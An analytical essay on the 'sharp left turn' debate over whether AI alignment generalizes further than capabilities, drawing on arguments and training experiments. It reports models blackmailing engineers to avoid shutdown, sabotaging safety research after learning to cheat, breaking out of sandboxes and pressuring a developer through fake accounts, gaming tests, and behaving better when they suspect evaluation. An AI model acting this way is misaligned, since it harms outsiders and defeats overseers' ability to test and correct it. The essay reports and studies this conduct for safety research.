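None of these arguments addresses how quickly capabilities will grow. Karnofsky treats the likelihood of a sharp left turn as a separate disagreement with Soares and Yudkowsky. He expects very fast progress, though not quite as "overnight" as he thinks they expect. Yudkowsky's case for fast gains relies mainly on human history. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* predicts that AI with general scientific ability will vastly outperform people immediately or very quickly. It introduces general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics, even though those brains evolved under no pressure to do it.

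The slope into Soares's well could be gentle, though the image may suggest a sudden fall. Many training tasks could teach the same general skills, whether over twenty years or over one weekend. The self-repair Bushnaq describes could speed up progress, since fixing one error helps an agent find the next. But he expects it to work on a small scale long before AI systems redesign themselves. Another reason to expect smoother progress is that companies train their systems directly on every skill that people will pay for, which leaves fewer skills for a single advance to unlock.

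## The case that alignment generalizes further than capabilities

Byrnes uses himself as an example in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* to explain a view opposed to Soares's. He does not know how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one, and he would not need to update that preference if he learned more biology. If AI systems can acquire preferences of this kind from people, their alignment could extend further than their capabilities.

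Millidge (2024) defends this view at length in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. He starts from a passing conjecture in a paper about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a language model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings. The language model, called the policy, is then trained to give answers that the reward model rates highly. The conjecture was that the reward model usually generalizes better than the policy. Millidge suspects that this is true much more widely, because judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about.

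### Judging and doing

Like the factors of 8,051, a good route can be much easier to check than to find. If someone wants a round trip through 20 towns that is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, they can check a proposed route by adding up 20 distances. Finding one could mean searching through about 61 million billion routes, although clever methods avoid trying them all. Millidge thinks the difference between checking and finding roughly matches the one between alignment and capabilities.

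In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope gave the more dramatic example of using biology to build molecular nanotechnology, or machines that assemble things molecule by molecule. Nobody knows which 20 proteins to start with, but it is obvious that the finished machines should not take anyone apart.

These examples concern outcomes that someone has already described. Judging a plan is harder because it requires predicting the plan's consequences. A person who opposes plagues could read a list of 20 proteins without realizing that they would start one. Checking that a plan harms nobody means checking all of its consequences, which is more like proving that no shorter route exists than like adding up the length of one route. An AI that can design the proteins can presumably also predict what they would do, so if it opposes plagues, it can apply that preference, but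 its human supervisors may not be able to make the same prediction. Millidge's argument is therefore stronger for an AI that already has good values than for people trying to find out whether it has them.

Millidge also argues that almost all human problems arise because people don't know what they want or can't achieve it, and very few arise because people mistake bad situations for good ones. Young children know what they want, even in situations that are new to them, long before they are good at getting it.

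The example of children doesn't fully support Millidge's argument. A toddler who wants another child's toy knows exactly what she wants, but it isn't what her parents want. Early development shows that preferences can form before skills and apply to new situations, but alignment also requires the right preferences. Adults misjudge important matters too. Byrnes points out that governments allow and often fund research on dangerous viruses even though they could stop it, and he considers the risk of a catastrophic leak wildly out of proportion to the benefits.

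### Values from text

Millidge argues that language models learn what people value mostly as a by-product of learning to predict text. He thinks the models already distinguish ethical from unethical situations about as well as people do.

As evidence that such judgements are easy, he points out that the reward model is often just a small addition to a large network. Suppose the large network represents an answer as 4,096 numbers. The simplest addition, a linear layer, multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results and a constant, so it has 4,097 parameters, less than a millionth as many as a network with 7 billion. If so few new parameters are enough to rate answers well, the large network must already have computed most of what the rating requires.

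But a layer of the same size might learn to predict whether an answer will flatter the user. So it is only reassuring that good values are easy to represent if bad ones are harder. Millidge considers human values relatively simple to compute, but *What Values May an AI Learn?*, part of an introductory series on alignment, argues that niceness is less simple than it seems to people, and that an AI may learn a patchwork of alien patterns instead of clean human concepts.

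In 2024, Millidge also cited how badly AI agents handled long tasks in realistic environments, compared with how well language models understood the world. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so this evidence is weaker now.

Millidge also argues that an AI that is unsure whether something is good can assume that it is bad. For example, it might score each plan by its estimated value minus its uncertainty about that value. A familiar plan with an estimated value of 5 and an uncertainty of 1 scores 4, while an unfamiliar plan with an estimated value of 9 and an uncertainty of 6 scores 3, so the AI chooses the familiar one. Capabilities have no equally simple rule, because an engineer who assumes that every unfamiliar material will fail still has to find one that works. Millidge accepts that such caution is often a poor strategy for an agent that needs to explore, but he considers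 it sensible for values. However, it only helps if the AI recognizes that it is uncertain, and a model that has learned to value flattery may be confident that flattery is good.

Millidge himself points out that a reward model can generalize well and still fail when a policy is optimized against it. Suppose the reward model badly overrates one answer in 10,000. Someone reading ordinary answers would rarely notice, but a policy that picks the highest-rated of 100,000 answers has about ten overrated ones among them and may well pick one. Developers can reduce the problem by penalizing the policy for straying far from its original behaviour. Millidge's warning is about policies that optimize directly against a much weaker reward model without any such restraint.

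### Eight methods and eleven advances

Pope's evidence comes from the history of AI research. His 2023 essay lists eight alignment methods and eleven recent advances in capabilities, and he expects none of the 88 possible pairs to clash catastrophically. The methods include RLHF and Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its own answers to follow written principles and then trains on the revisions. The advances include better rules for balancing a network's size against the amount of training text, storing numbers with only eight bits, and letting a model look up documents while it writes.

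He does expect some interference. Adding document retrieval to a model would probably disrupt the RLHF settings that developers had found, and would give them another component to analyse. But he thinks they could fix this with ordinary engineering, without abandoning RLHF. He makes the same argument in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, where he also describes progress towards general AI as fast but smooth. The researchers behind the eleven advances weren't trying to keep alignment methods working, so he thinks a deliberate effort could reduce the interference further.

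Pope wants researchers to test this by picking a method and an advance at random and measuring whether the advance makes the method less effective. A fairly small study could detect a common problem. If 11 of the 88 pairs clashed, a random sample of 20 would miss all of them only about 5 percent of the time. If only one pair clashed, the sample would miss it 77 percent of the time. That clash could still matter a great deal if the advance was important enough for every company to adopt.

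He makes an exception for methods that rely on the details of a network's internal structure, since different kinds of network need different tools. But on AXRP, he described one method that transferred better than this exception might suggest. Researchers led by Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, an AI research group, took an improved method for finding signs of truth inside transformers, the usual kind of language model, and applied it to an LSTM, a different kind of network, where it worked immediately. This is encouraging, but LSTMs are the older design, so the result didn't test whether the method would still work after an advance in capabilities.

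A more basic objection is that the eleven advances are changes in how developers build and train models, while the sharp left turn is a change in what a model can do. Someone who expects a turn would also expect RLHF to keep working when a model uses eight-bit numbers. Pope uses the pairs to discuss the possibility that AI systems will speed up AI research, and they are more relevant there. If automated research consists of many small improvements like these, his evidence is good. It is weak evidence about an advance that gives a system a new way of learning.

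Pope thinks systems that refine their own training data are riskier, but still manageable. He argues that training a model to act a certain way in some circumstances mainly makes it act similarly in similar circumstances. He adds that models already train on a huge variety of internet text, and that if much of it could break alignment methods, those methods would not work today.

### Knowing what people want and wanting it

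A fraudster who writes to lonely pensioners may understand their hopes and fears better than their own children do. The letters depend on this understanding, but it doesn't make the fraudster kinder. An AI could likewise understand human values very well and use that understanding to pursue other goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not dispute that a highly capable AI will understand what people want, so Millidge's essay is least effective against them where it concludes that future systems will probably understand human values. His fuller argument has three steps: the large network represents what people value, the reward model uses that representation to rate answers, and training makes the policy act accordingly. The evidence about text and small reward models supports the first two steps. Millidge admits he does not fully understand how to carry out the third step for an agent that acts partly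 by planning and partly by habit.

Optimists can reply that if a concept is easy to learn, training can also easily connect it to a model's decisions. A model might then become decent while it is still too weak to do much damage, and could help keep its successors decent. This is a claim about motivation, so it answers the objection. But "what raters approve of" is also an easy concept to learn, and training rewards it directly.

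Pope and Filan discussed this problem on AXRP. Pope argued that networks learn smooth rules more readily than rules that depend on tiny details. "Always be honest" is smoother than "be honest unless this person won't notice", which requires the model to predict for each person and each problem whether a lie would succeed. Filan replied that smoothness could instead favour "always do what raters like", because doing what people really want requires the model to keep track of where the ratings are wrong. Pope agreed that training pushes a model towards highly rated behaviour, but he expects the model to repeat the kinds of thinking that earned high ratings, not to start killing people or take control of the rating system. If he is right, imperfect ratings are more likely to produce flattery than a catastrophe.

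He also described an informal test of several OpenAI models. He told them about a button that would make them hate humans, and argued that they should push it because someone who hated humans would think pushing it was a good idea. An early model, text-davinci-001, agreed to push it. A later one, text-davinci-003, refused but could not explain what was wrong with the argument. GPT-4 pointed out that the argument confused its present preferences with its future ones. So the models' judgement improved along with their other abilities, although answers to a puzzle are only weak evidence of what they would do with a real button.

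A commenter on Byrnes's review argues that goals generalize well when they refer to concepts and poorly when they refer to sensations. For example, a dislike of the smell of rotten meat doesn't protect anyone from an odourless poison, but a dislike of poison does. Genes have little room to specify concepts, so human drives rely heavily on sensations, whereas developers can train a language model on concepts from the start. This is an advantage, but experiments are needed to test whether training makes a model base its decisions on the right concept. In one experiment, OpenAI found that the effect of its alignment training faded as situations became less like the training data.

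### Two meanings of "further"

The two sides often mean different things by "generalizes further." It can mean that a property, once a system has it, applies in a wider range of situations. It can also mean that training more reliably produces the property in a form that lasts outside training.

Suppose a delivery firm trains 100 couriers in one town to drive and to leave parcels sealed. One of them, Ana, sincerely respects other people's privacy. She would leave any parcel sealed, in any country and on any vehicle, but her driving skills would be little use on a boat. Her honesty generalizes to a wider range of situations than her driving. Now suppose that 95 of the couriers can drive well in other towns, but only 60 leave parcels sealed when nobody is watching. Driving then generalizes more reliably than honesty across the firm, even though Ana's honesty has a wider range than her driving.

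Millidge's and Pope's examples are mostly about the range of situations an AI's values can cover, while Soares and Yudkowsky are mostly concerned with how reliable those values are. In Byrnes's similar description of the disagreement, the optimists argue that an AI with a robust motive to be helpful or obedient can follow it in a wide variety of situations, and the pessimists ask whether the motive is robust, especially when the AI keeps discovering new ideas and options.

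If everyone adopted the optimists' meaning, Soares and Yudkowsky would have to concede that an AI that firmly opposed plagues would not need fresh training on that point when it learned to design viruses. They would also have to stop treating an increase in ability as a reason, by itself, to expect good values to fail. They could still argue that values, though they apply widely, don't settle every case. Nanomachines should obviously take apart zero people, but the answer is less obvious if someone proposes using them to take apart a dying patient's brain in order to copy it. Similarly, a person who opposes plagues may have no settled opinion about a vaccine that spreads from person to person.

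Under the pessimists' meaning, most of Millidge's evidence wouldn't settle the dispute. The ease of checking solutions, the small size of reward models and the early preferences of children don't show how often training produces an AI that wants what its developers want. Pope's argument would be less affected, because his pairs concern whether training methods keep working. But he would need to show that those methods instil values that last when nobody is checking, as well as producing good behaviour that developers can measure.

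Neither comparison depends on human evolution. Researchers could test range by giving new abilities to a system with known preferences and checking whether those preferences still guide it. They could test reliability by training many systems and counting how many behave well in unfamiliar situations when they appear to be unsupervised. If humans turned out never to have departed from genetic fitness, the pessimists would lose an example, but the results of these experiments wouldn't change.

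### When people can no longer follow

The optimists can also argue that an AI that is unsure whether people would approve of a plan can ask them or choose a safer plan. This works as long as the people understand what they are approving.

Filan argued on AXRP that this understanding will run out for alignment first. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he thinks that an AI learns skills from the world that carry over between tasks, while only fallible people can judge whether its plans are good. Pope answered that skills transfer less than Filan supposed. Scientists who learned to edit genes with CRISPR, for example, did not also learn to build nanotechnology. Filan replied that people had also learned better ways of doing science, which help in every field. Pope agreed that AI systems would become better than people at learning from data, but said they would still need data from each new field.

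He concludes from this that people could also study any experiments that allow training to tell good nanotechnology plans from bad ones, which gives him hope. A model that looks up past experiments while it plans, for instance, would leave a list of the ones it used.

Such a list would help, but people could have access to the data and still not keep up with it. Reading the records of 50,000 experiments at ten minutes each would take one person about four working years. The experiments would also mainly show whether a design works, not what the AI intends to use it for. Pope's argument is therefore a good reason to expect supervision to last longer than pessimists fear, but a weaker reason to expect it to last indefinitely. Bushnaq argues in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* that once supervision ends, any remaining mismatch in the AI's goals will tend to persist, since nothing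 outside the AI corrects it.

Byrnes has another worry, which applies even if an AI follows human preferences perfectly. People often imagine that AI will help with problems such as the dangerous virus research by persuading governments to stop it. An AI that can persuade people of true and useful things can also persuade them of false and harmful ones, so it needs good judgement about what to argue for. It can't get that judgement just by deferring to people's current preferences, because those preferences led to the research. The argument that alignment generalizes further assumes that human preferences guide the AI, so it is little help with an AI whose job is to question those preferences.

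One alternative Byrnes discusses is to stop trying to predict the outcome. People already entrust the future to each new generation without knowing what it will choose, and most are comfortable doing so. Developers could try to give AI systems human-like social and moral drives, then accept whatever the systems come to want after learning and reflection. Byrnes does not think the training methods companies used when he wrote would lead to this by default.

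## What experiments on AI systems show

Researchers can test parts of the generalization gap claim directly by putting an AI system in a new situation and checking separately whether its skills and its goals carry over. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations, using simple video games. More recent experiments use large language models.

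### The coin that moved

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, so going right and getting the coin earned the same reward. When they tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

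Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Their definition has two conditions: the agent earns little reward in the new situation, and its moves look more like the pursuit of some goal than like the output of a mechanical rule. If *τ* is the sequence of moves, the condition about goals is

*p*_agt(*τ*) > *p*_dev(*τ*)

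where *p*_agt is the probability of those moves averaged over the goals an agent might have, and *p*_dev is their probability averaged over mechanical rules. Suppose a character has four options at each step and makes ten moves in a row that bring it closer to the right-hand wall. If the only mechanical rule under consideration picks moves at random, *p*_dev is (1/4)^10, or about one in a million. An agent that wants to reach the wall and picks the best move 90 percent of the time would make all ten moves with a probability of 0.35. Even if this goal gets only 1 percent of the weight among possible goals, *p*_agt is at least 3,600 times *p*_dev. The character is evidently pursuing something, and if it runs past the coin on the way, the coin probably isn't it.

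Another game rewarded the agent only for opening chests, and each chest took one key to open. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless. It had apparently learned to value keys for themselves. Soares worries about something similar, that rewarding an AI for ambitious results will teach it to seek resources.

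A raw score can make this kind of failure look like partial success. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. Agents often hit the coin by accident on their way to the wall, and the small difference between the two scores may only reflect the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

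The failure was also easy to prevent. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent could find coins anywhere in a level after training with them spread over just the last fifth. This supports the reply that developers can add feedback about goals, as the pharmacy chain could with its editable orders. But the researchers knew which feature to vary because they had created the ambiguity.

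The CoinRun experiment shows that skills can survive a change that a goal doesn't, which is the kind of event the gap claim predicts. It does not show capabilities spreading far, because the agent met the same kinds of obstacles in the same game and was not tested on another. Langosco and colleagues mention human evolution to illustrate how a difficult goal gives rise to easier substitutes such as food and love, but their results do not depend on that comparison.

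### Stories about good and bad AIs

Language models are trained on many texts about malicious AIs, and might learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave. In March 2026, OpenAI tested whether training on different texts would change a model's behavior. Its researchers took a model that had been trained to predict text and was about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which AIs chose the right action in tempting situations, and another on 230,000 documents in which AIs chose the wrong one. The documents included invented news articles, textbook chapters and film plots. A third copy was trained on neither set. The researchers then gave all three copies the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, but no safety training, which might have blurred the differences.

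The effect of the documents depended on how closely a test resembled them. On multiple-choice questions about fictional AIs, the copies ranked in the expected order. In ordinary chat, the copy given documents about good AIs and the copy given documents about bad AIs scored about the same on most tests, and both scored at least as well as the copy given neither. On a benchmark of concern for people's long-term well-being, the copy given documents about bad AIs did better than the one given documents about good AIs. In tests where the models acted as agents, such as programming problems they could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

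The three copies also did equally well on graduate-level science questions and programming contests. These tests were a control, to make sure that no copy behaved differently just because it was more capable. They don't show that capabilities carried over while alignment faded, because nobody measured how far the copies' programming skill extended beyond the problems they had practised on.

The experiment shows that one way of teaching good conduct had little effect in realistic settings. The bad examples lost their influence there too, which is evidence against the fear that science fiction will corrupt AI systems. OpenAI's researchers suggest that each set of documents may have been too small, at about 340 million tokens (short pieces of text), or that the documents should come earlier in training.

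### Rewarding good conduct

OpenAI had more success with rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes a model for which 5 percent of the usual reinforcement learning data was replaced with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. In one example, a director wants the lights on a warehouse's 620 robots to look brighter before important visitors arrive, which would take a software update. A good answer avoids the update if possible, or limits it to a few robots that are charging. The researchers compared this model with one trained on only the usual data, using the same amount of computation.

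The researchers tested both models on 53 evaluations of alignment, safety and health advice that other teams had built for other purposes. The model with the new data did better on 44 of them, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It did statistically significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on three.

A narrower experiment tested more strictly how far good conduct generalizes. All the replacement conversations were about health, and the evaluations were about other subjects. The model improved on 17 of the 19 evaluations. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, though none of the health conversations involved programming. This large effect is the best experimental evidence so far for the optimists' view of how widely good conduct can apply, although a score of 0.400 still leaves room for a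 lot of cheating.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to rule out simpler explanations. When they kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits, they found no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations. The model trained with the new data refused more requests on the alignment evaluations (23.9 against 13.2 percent), but it still scored better on 19 of 20 evaluations when they counted only questions that both models had answered. Its capabilities didn't suffer, and its score on a test of realistic software engineering rose from 23.4 to 30.5 percent.

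### Reasons and demonstrations

Anthropic's experience shows how much the training method matters. In 2025, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. That training worked well for models used mostly for chat, but it did not carry over reliably to situations in which a model could read a company's email and act on its own.

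This looks like an example of the generalization gap, because the models could use their skills in a setting where their good behaviour did not carry over. However, developers were also rapidly adding new kinds of tasks to capabilities training. If they train a model to use tools but teach it to behave well only in conversation, its skills extend to more settings partly because they were trained in more settings. A fair test of generalization would train both skills and good behaviour on the same range of tasks.

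Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. With nearly three times as much data of this kind, it fell to about 1 percent.

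The researchers got the same result with a very different set of data, made up of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. The AI faces no dilemma itself and takes no actions. This set had 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million in the large set of imitation tests. Training on it also produced the best results on a broader automated audit, where training on imitation tests had not reduced misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19 percent.

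The weak effect of the first remedy supports Yudkowsky's expectation that training will often produce local patches, because the models had seen the correct action thousands of times in similar situations and still often failed to take it. The advice conversations are evidence against a more general pessimism, since a small amount of teaching in one setting changed behaviour in another. How far alignment generalizes therefore depends on what developers teach and how, so a single experiment can't measure it for all cases.

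Other results suggest that the models learned the lesson only partly. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI had a different name, so some of its good conduct may have been tied to the character called Claude. Even after the improved training, models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating.

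### When bad lessons spread

Bad behaviour can generalize widely too. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on the narrow task of writing insecure computer code also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. In an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), a model learned about ways of cheating and then practised on tasks where cheating earned rewards. It learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety research.

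One explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its training text. Rewarding it for insecure code strengthens the characters who would write such code, who would also lie and give harmful advice. Jagadeesh and colleagues inferred from this idea that rewarding decent behaviour in one domain should likewise strengthen decent characters.

These findings count against one part of the pessimists' case, the claim that models learn only shallow lessons about conduct, since training on insecure code changed the models' behaviour outside coding too. But they also show that a small fault in training can damage a model's behaviour in many areas, including ones where developers had seen no problem. Generalizing moral lessons widely therefore makes a model safer if the lessons are good and more dangerous if they are bad. Bushnaq expects real training to contain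 many such faults.

A model can also learn different things from the same behaviour, depending on whether it was told to behave that way. If developers tell a model to misbehave during training, it becomes less likely to misbehave later when nobody asks it to, presumably because it was following instructions rather than learning to cheat unasked. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this method, called inoculation prompting, can limit how much cheating leads to other bad behaviour.

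Training on beneficial data may also give a model some protection against later harmful training. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models to give bad medical advice. One had previously been through reinforcement learning with beneficial data, and its score on a test of general misalignment fell by only 0.08. The other had received no reinforcement learning, and its score fell by 0.36. Because of this difference between the models, the protection might have come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the beneficial data. Resistance to retraining can also be undesirable, because it would make a bad character harder to correct.

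### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

The sharp left turn is about what happens as models become more capable, but most of these experiments compare models of about the same ability. Comparing successive versions of a company's models is more relevant, although the versions also differ in many other ways.

In a test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but left the model connected to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

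Mythos 5.2 did much better than Mythos 5 on a related test, which used a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems). Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026). Mythos 5.2 is also more capable. METR (2026) judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". Fable 5.1 is a more restricted release of the same model as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as an advance on earlier models in coding and scientific reasoning.

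So capabilities rose while this kind of misbehaviour fell to less than a tenth of its former rate. This counts against the view that every gain in capability makes alignment worse, but Soares doesn't hold that view. His prediction concerns systems that have begun to generalize very well. The sequence is better evidence about whether people can correct such faults. People noticed this one, published it in August, and had a model with little of it by November. We would expect this if progress is slow enough to allow correction, though nine runs had affected outsiders before anyone intervened.

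In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gave a more cautious assessment than the 3.1 percent might suggest. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results because they report the methods that worked best. Lindsey's assessment is also a judgement about many attempts, not an experiment with a stated failure rate.

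METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They attributed the low risk less to safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but required no redactions.

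This matters for the gap claim because safety that depends on limited capability disappears as models improve. If METR is right that limited capability kept the risk low in July, that low risk is little evidence of how a much more capable model would behave.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its conclusion partly on experience with earlier models, which it considers evidence that the newer ones have no severe hidden misalignment. It also lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale." The inference from earlier models is reasonable if models change gradually, but it would fail in a sharp left turn. No one can predict from the evidence about Mythos whether the next change will be gradual or sudden.

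### Models that suspect a test

A model might also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. In its sandbox tests, Mythos 5.2 said so more often than other recent Claude models. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because their training has improved or because they recognize evaluations more often.

In Anthropic's audits, an investigator uses tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that this happened in 43 percent of the audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for the earlier Opus 5. It criticises Anthropic for not estimating how this awareness changed the model's behaviour,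 or even in which direction. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose that suspicion prevents all misbehaviour in a fraction *s* of the sandbox scenarios and has no effect in the rest. The rate of misbehaviour without suspicion would then be

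3.1% / (1 − *s*)

If *s* is 0.43, this rate is 5.4 percent, far below Mythos 5's 39 percent. If *s* is 0.96, it is 78 percent, twice Mythos 5's rate. Neither value of *s* comes from the sandbox tests, and a model that considers whether it is being tested may act as it would otherwise. But the 3.1 percent is compatible with either a great improvement over Mythos 5 or no improvement at all.

Using material from real conversations can reduce the problem. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations in Jagadeesh and colleagues' study did so, and their model improved on 14 of them, by an average of 3.6 points. By subtraction, the average gain on the other 37 was about 11.5 points. The model therefore showed some improvement in realistic conditions, but the smaller gain there is a reason for caution about the headline figure. The two groups of evaluations also covered different behaviours, so test awareness may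 not explain the difference.

Companies' training can create a related problem even if the model suspects nothing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Anthropic's first remedy for blackmail could have had this effect, since it lowered the blackmail rate on the tests but left the results of broader audits unchanged. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect.

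### No common scale

Even perfectly accurate tests would not show directly that capabilities generalize further than alignment, because there is no agreed way to compare the two. Suppose developers train a model on medical questions and then test it on legal ones. It answers 80 percent of the medical questions correctly and 60 percent of the legal ones, and it is honest in 98 percent of its medical answers and 94 percent of its legal ones. The model has kept 75 percent of its accuracy and 96 percent of its honesty, so honesty seems to have generalized better. But honesty has generalized worse if the comparison is between failure rates, because dishonest answers have tripled, from 2 to 6 percent, while wrong answers have doubled, from 20 to 40 percent.

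Researchers also have no neutral measure of how far a new situation is from the training data. Moving the coin hardly changed the skills that CoinRun required, but it separated two goals that had always coincided in training. Harder jumps would have demanded more skill while keeping those goals together. Experimenters can therefore make either skills or goals look fragile by choosing what to change.

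Alignment may not be a single trait. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared a range of OpenAI models on many alignment evaluations. If a single trait determined all the scores, a model that did well on one evaluation would nearly always do well on the others. The average correlation between evaluations was only 0.107, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. This was still more than chance would produce, and a single factor accounted for 28.2 percent of the variation, compared with at most about 21 percent in shuffled data. So the evaluations have something in common, but a model can be hard to corrupt and still flatter people.

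The two senses of "further" add to the difficulty. The health experiment is mainly evidence about how widely a lesson can apply, while the pessimists want to know how often training produces reliable values. Counting failures helps answer that question only for situations like those tested. If a model passes all of 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, since a model with that rate would pass them all about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 times in a million similar tasks. The thousand tests may provide no evidence of how the model would act if it had a rare opportunity to seize power, which nobody can safely stage.

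### Whether anything could count against the prediction

Dismissing good behaviour before the turn seems to make the prediction unfalsifiable, and Soares expected objections like this. In a footnote to the 2022 post, he imagines a critic asking whether he will keep believing that alignment is hard "even as we get evidence that it's easy". He answers that he is naming in advance some observations that would not count against his view, which is different from ignoring evidence once it arrives. One such observation is a language model answering moral questions as well as it answers other questions, because both he and his opponents would expect it.

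This answer is good but incomplete. A theory can agree with its rivals about some observations and still be falsifiable by later ones. But Soares did not specify which thresholds of ability AI systems would have to pass without a turn to change his mind. AI systems have since helped to prove famous open conjectures without anything like the turn he describes, and his statement doesn't determine whether that counts as passing such a threshold. He adds that full superintelligence without a turn would convince him, but would come too late to be useful.

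If bad behaviour in today's models is evidence for the gap claim, good behaviour must be evidence against it, though perhaps much weaker. Suppose someone gives the claim a probability of 50 percent and thinks a model would pass a blackmail test with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.9 if it is false. A failure should raise their probability for the claim to 67 percent, because 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1) is about 0.67. A pass should lower it to 47 percent, because 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9) is about 0.47. A person can ignore a pass only if they think it is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, and then they must ignore a failure too.

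In the supplement to their 2025 book, Soares and Yudkowsky cite blackmail by Claude Opus 4. To be consistent, they should count the later fall in such behaviour as some evidence against their view. They could reasonably give it less weight if models increasingly recognize the tests, since even a badly misaligned model might then pass. Likewise, optimists who treat the 3.1 percent as good news about Mythos 5.2 should have treated the 39 percent as bad news about Mythos 5.

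A more specific version of the worry would be easier to test. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by a researcher at Anthropic, called most of the models of late 2025 "pretty well aligned" but argued that developers had not yet met the difficult cases. The misbehaving models so far had been easy to catch because they wrote down their bad reasoning and treated invented scenarios as real. The paper described the main danger as training on long tasks that affect the real world, such as running a business. These tasks reward an AI for gathering money and influence. Two years earlier, the same researcher had estimated a 20 to 25 percent chance that such training would lead to catastrophic misalignment.

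This specifies the kind of training that should cause the trouble, so people can look for the trouble before any general leap in ability. Researchers could train small models to run simulated companies for long periods and use tools that read the models' internal states to check whether they begin to hide their aims. If many such models stayed honest when they had no reason to suspect a test, the estimate of 20 to 25 percent should fall. Soares could still answer that none of the models was yet capable enough for the sharp left turn.
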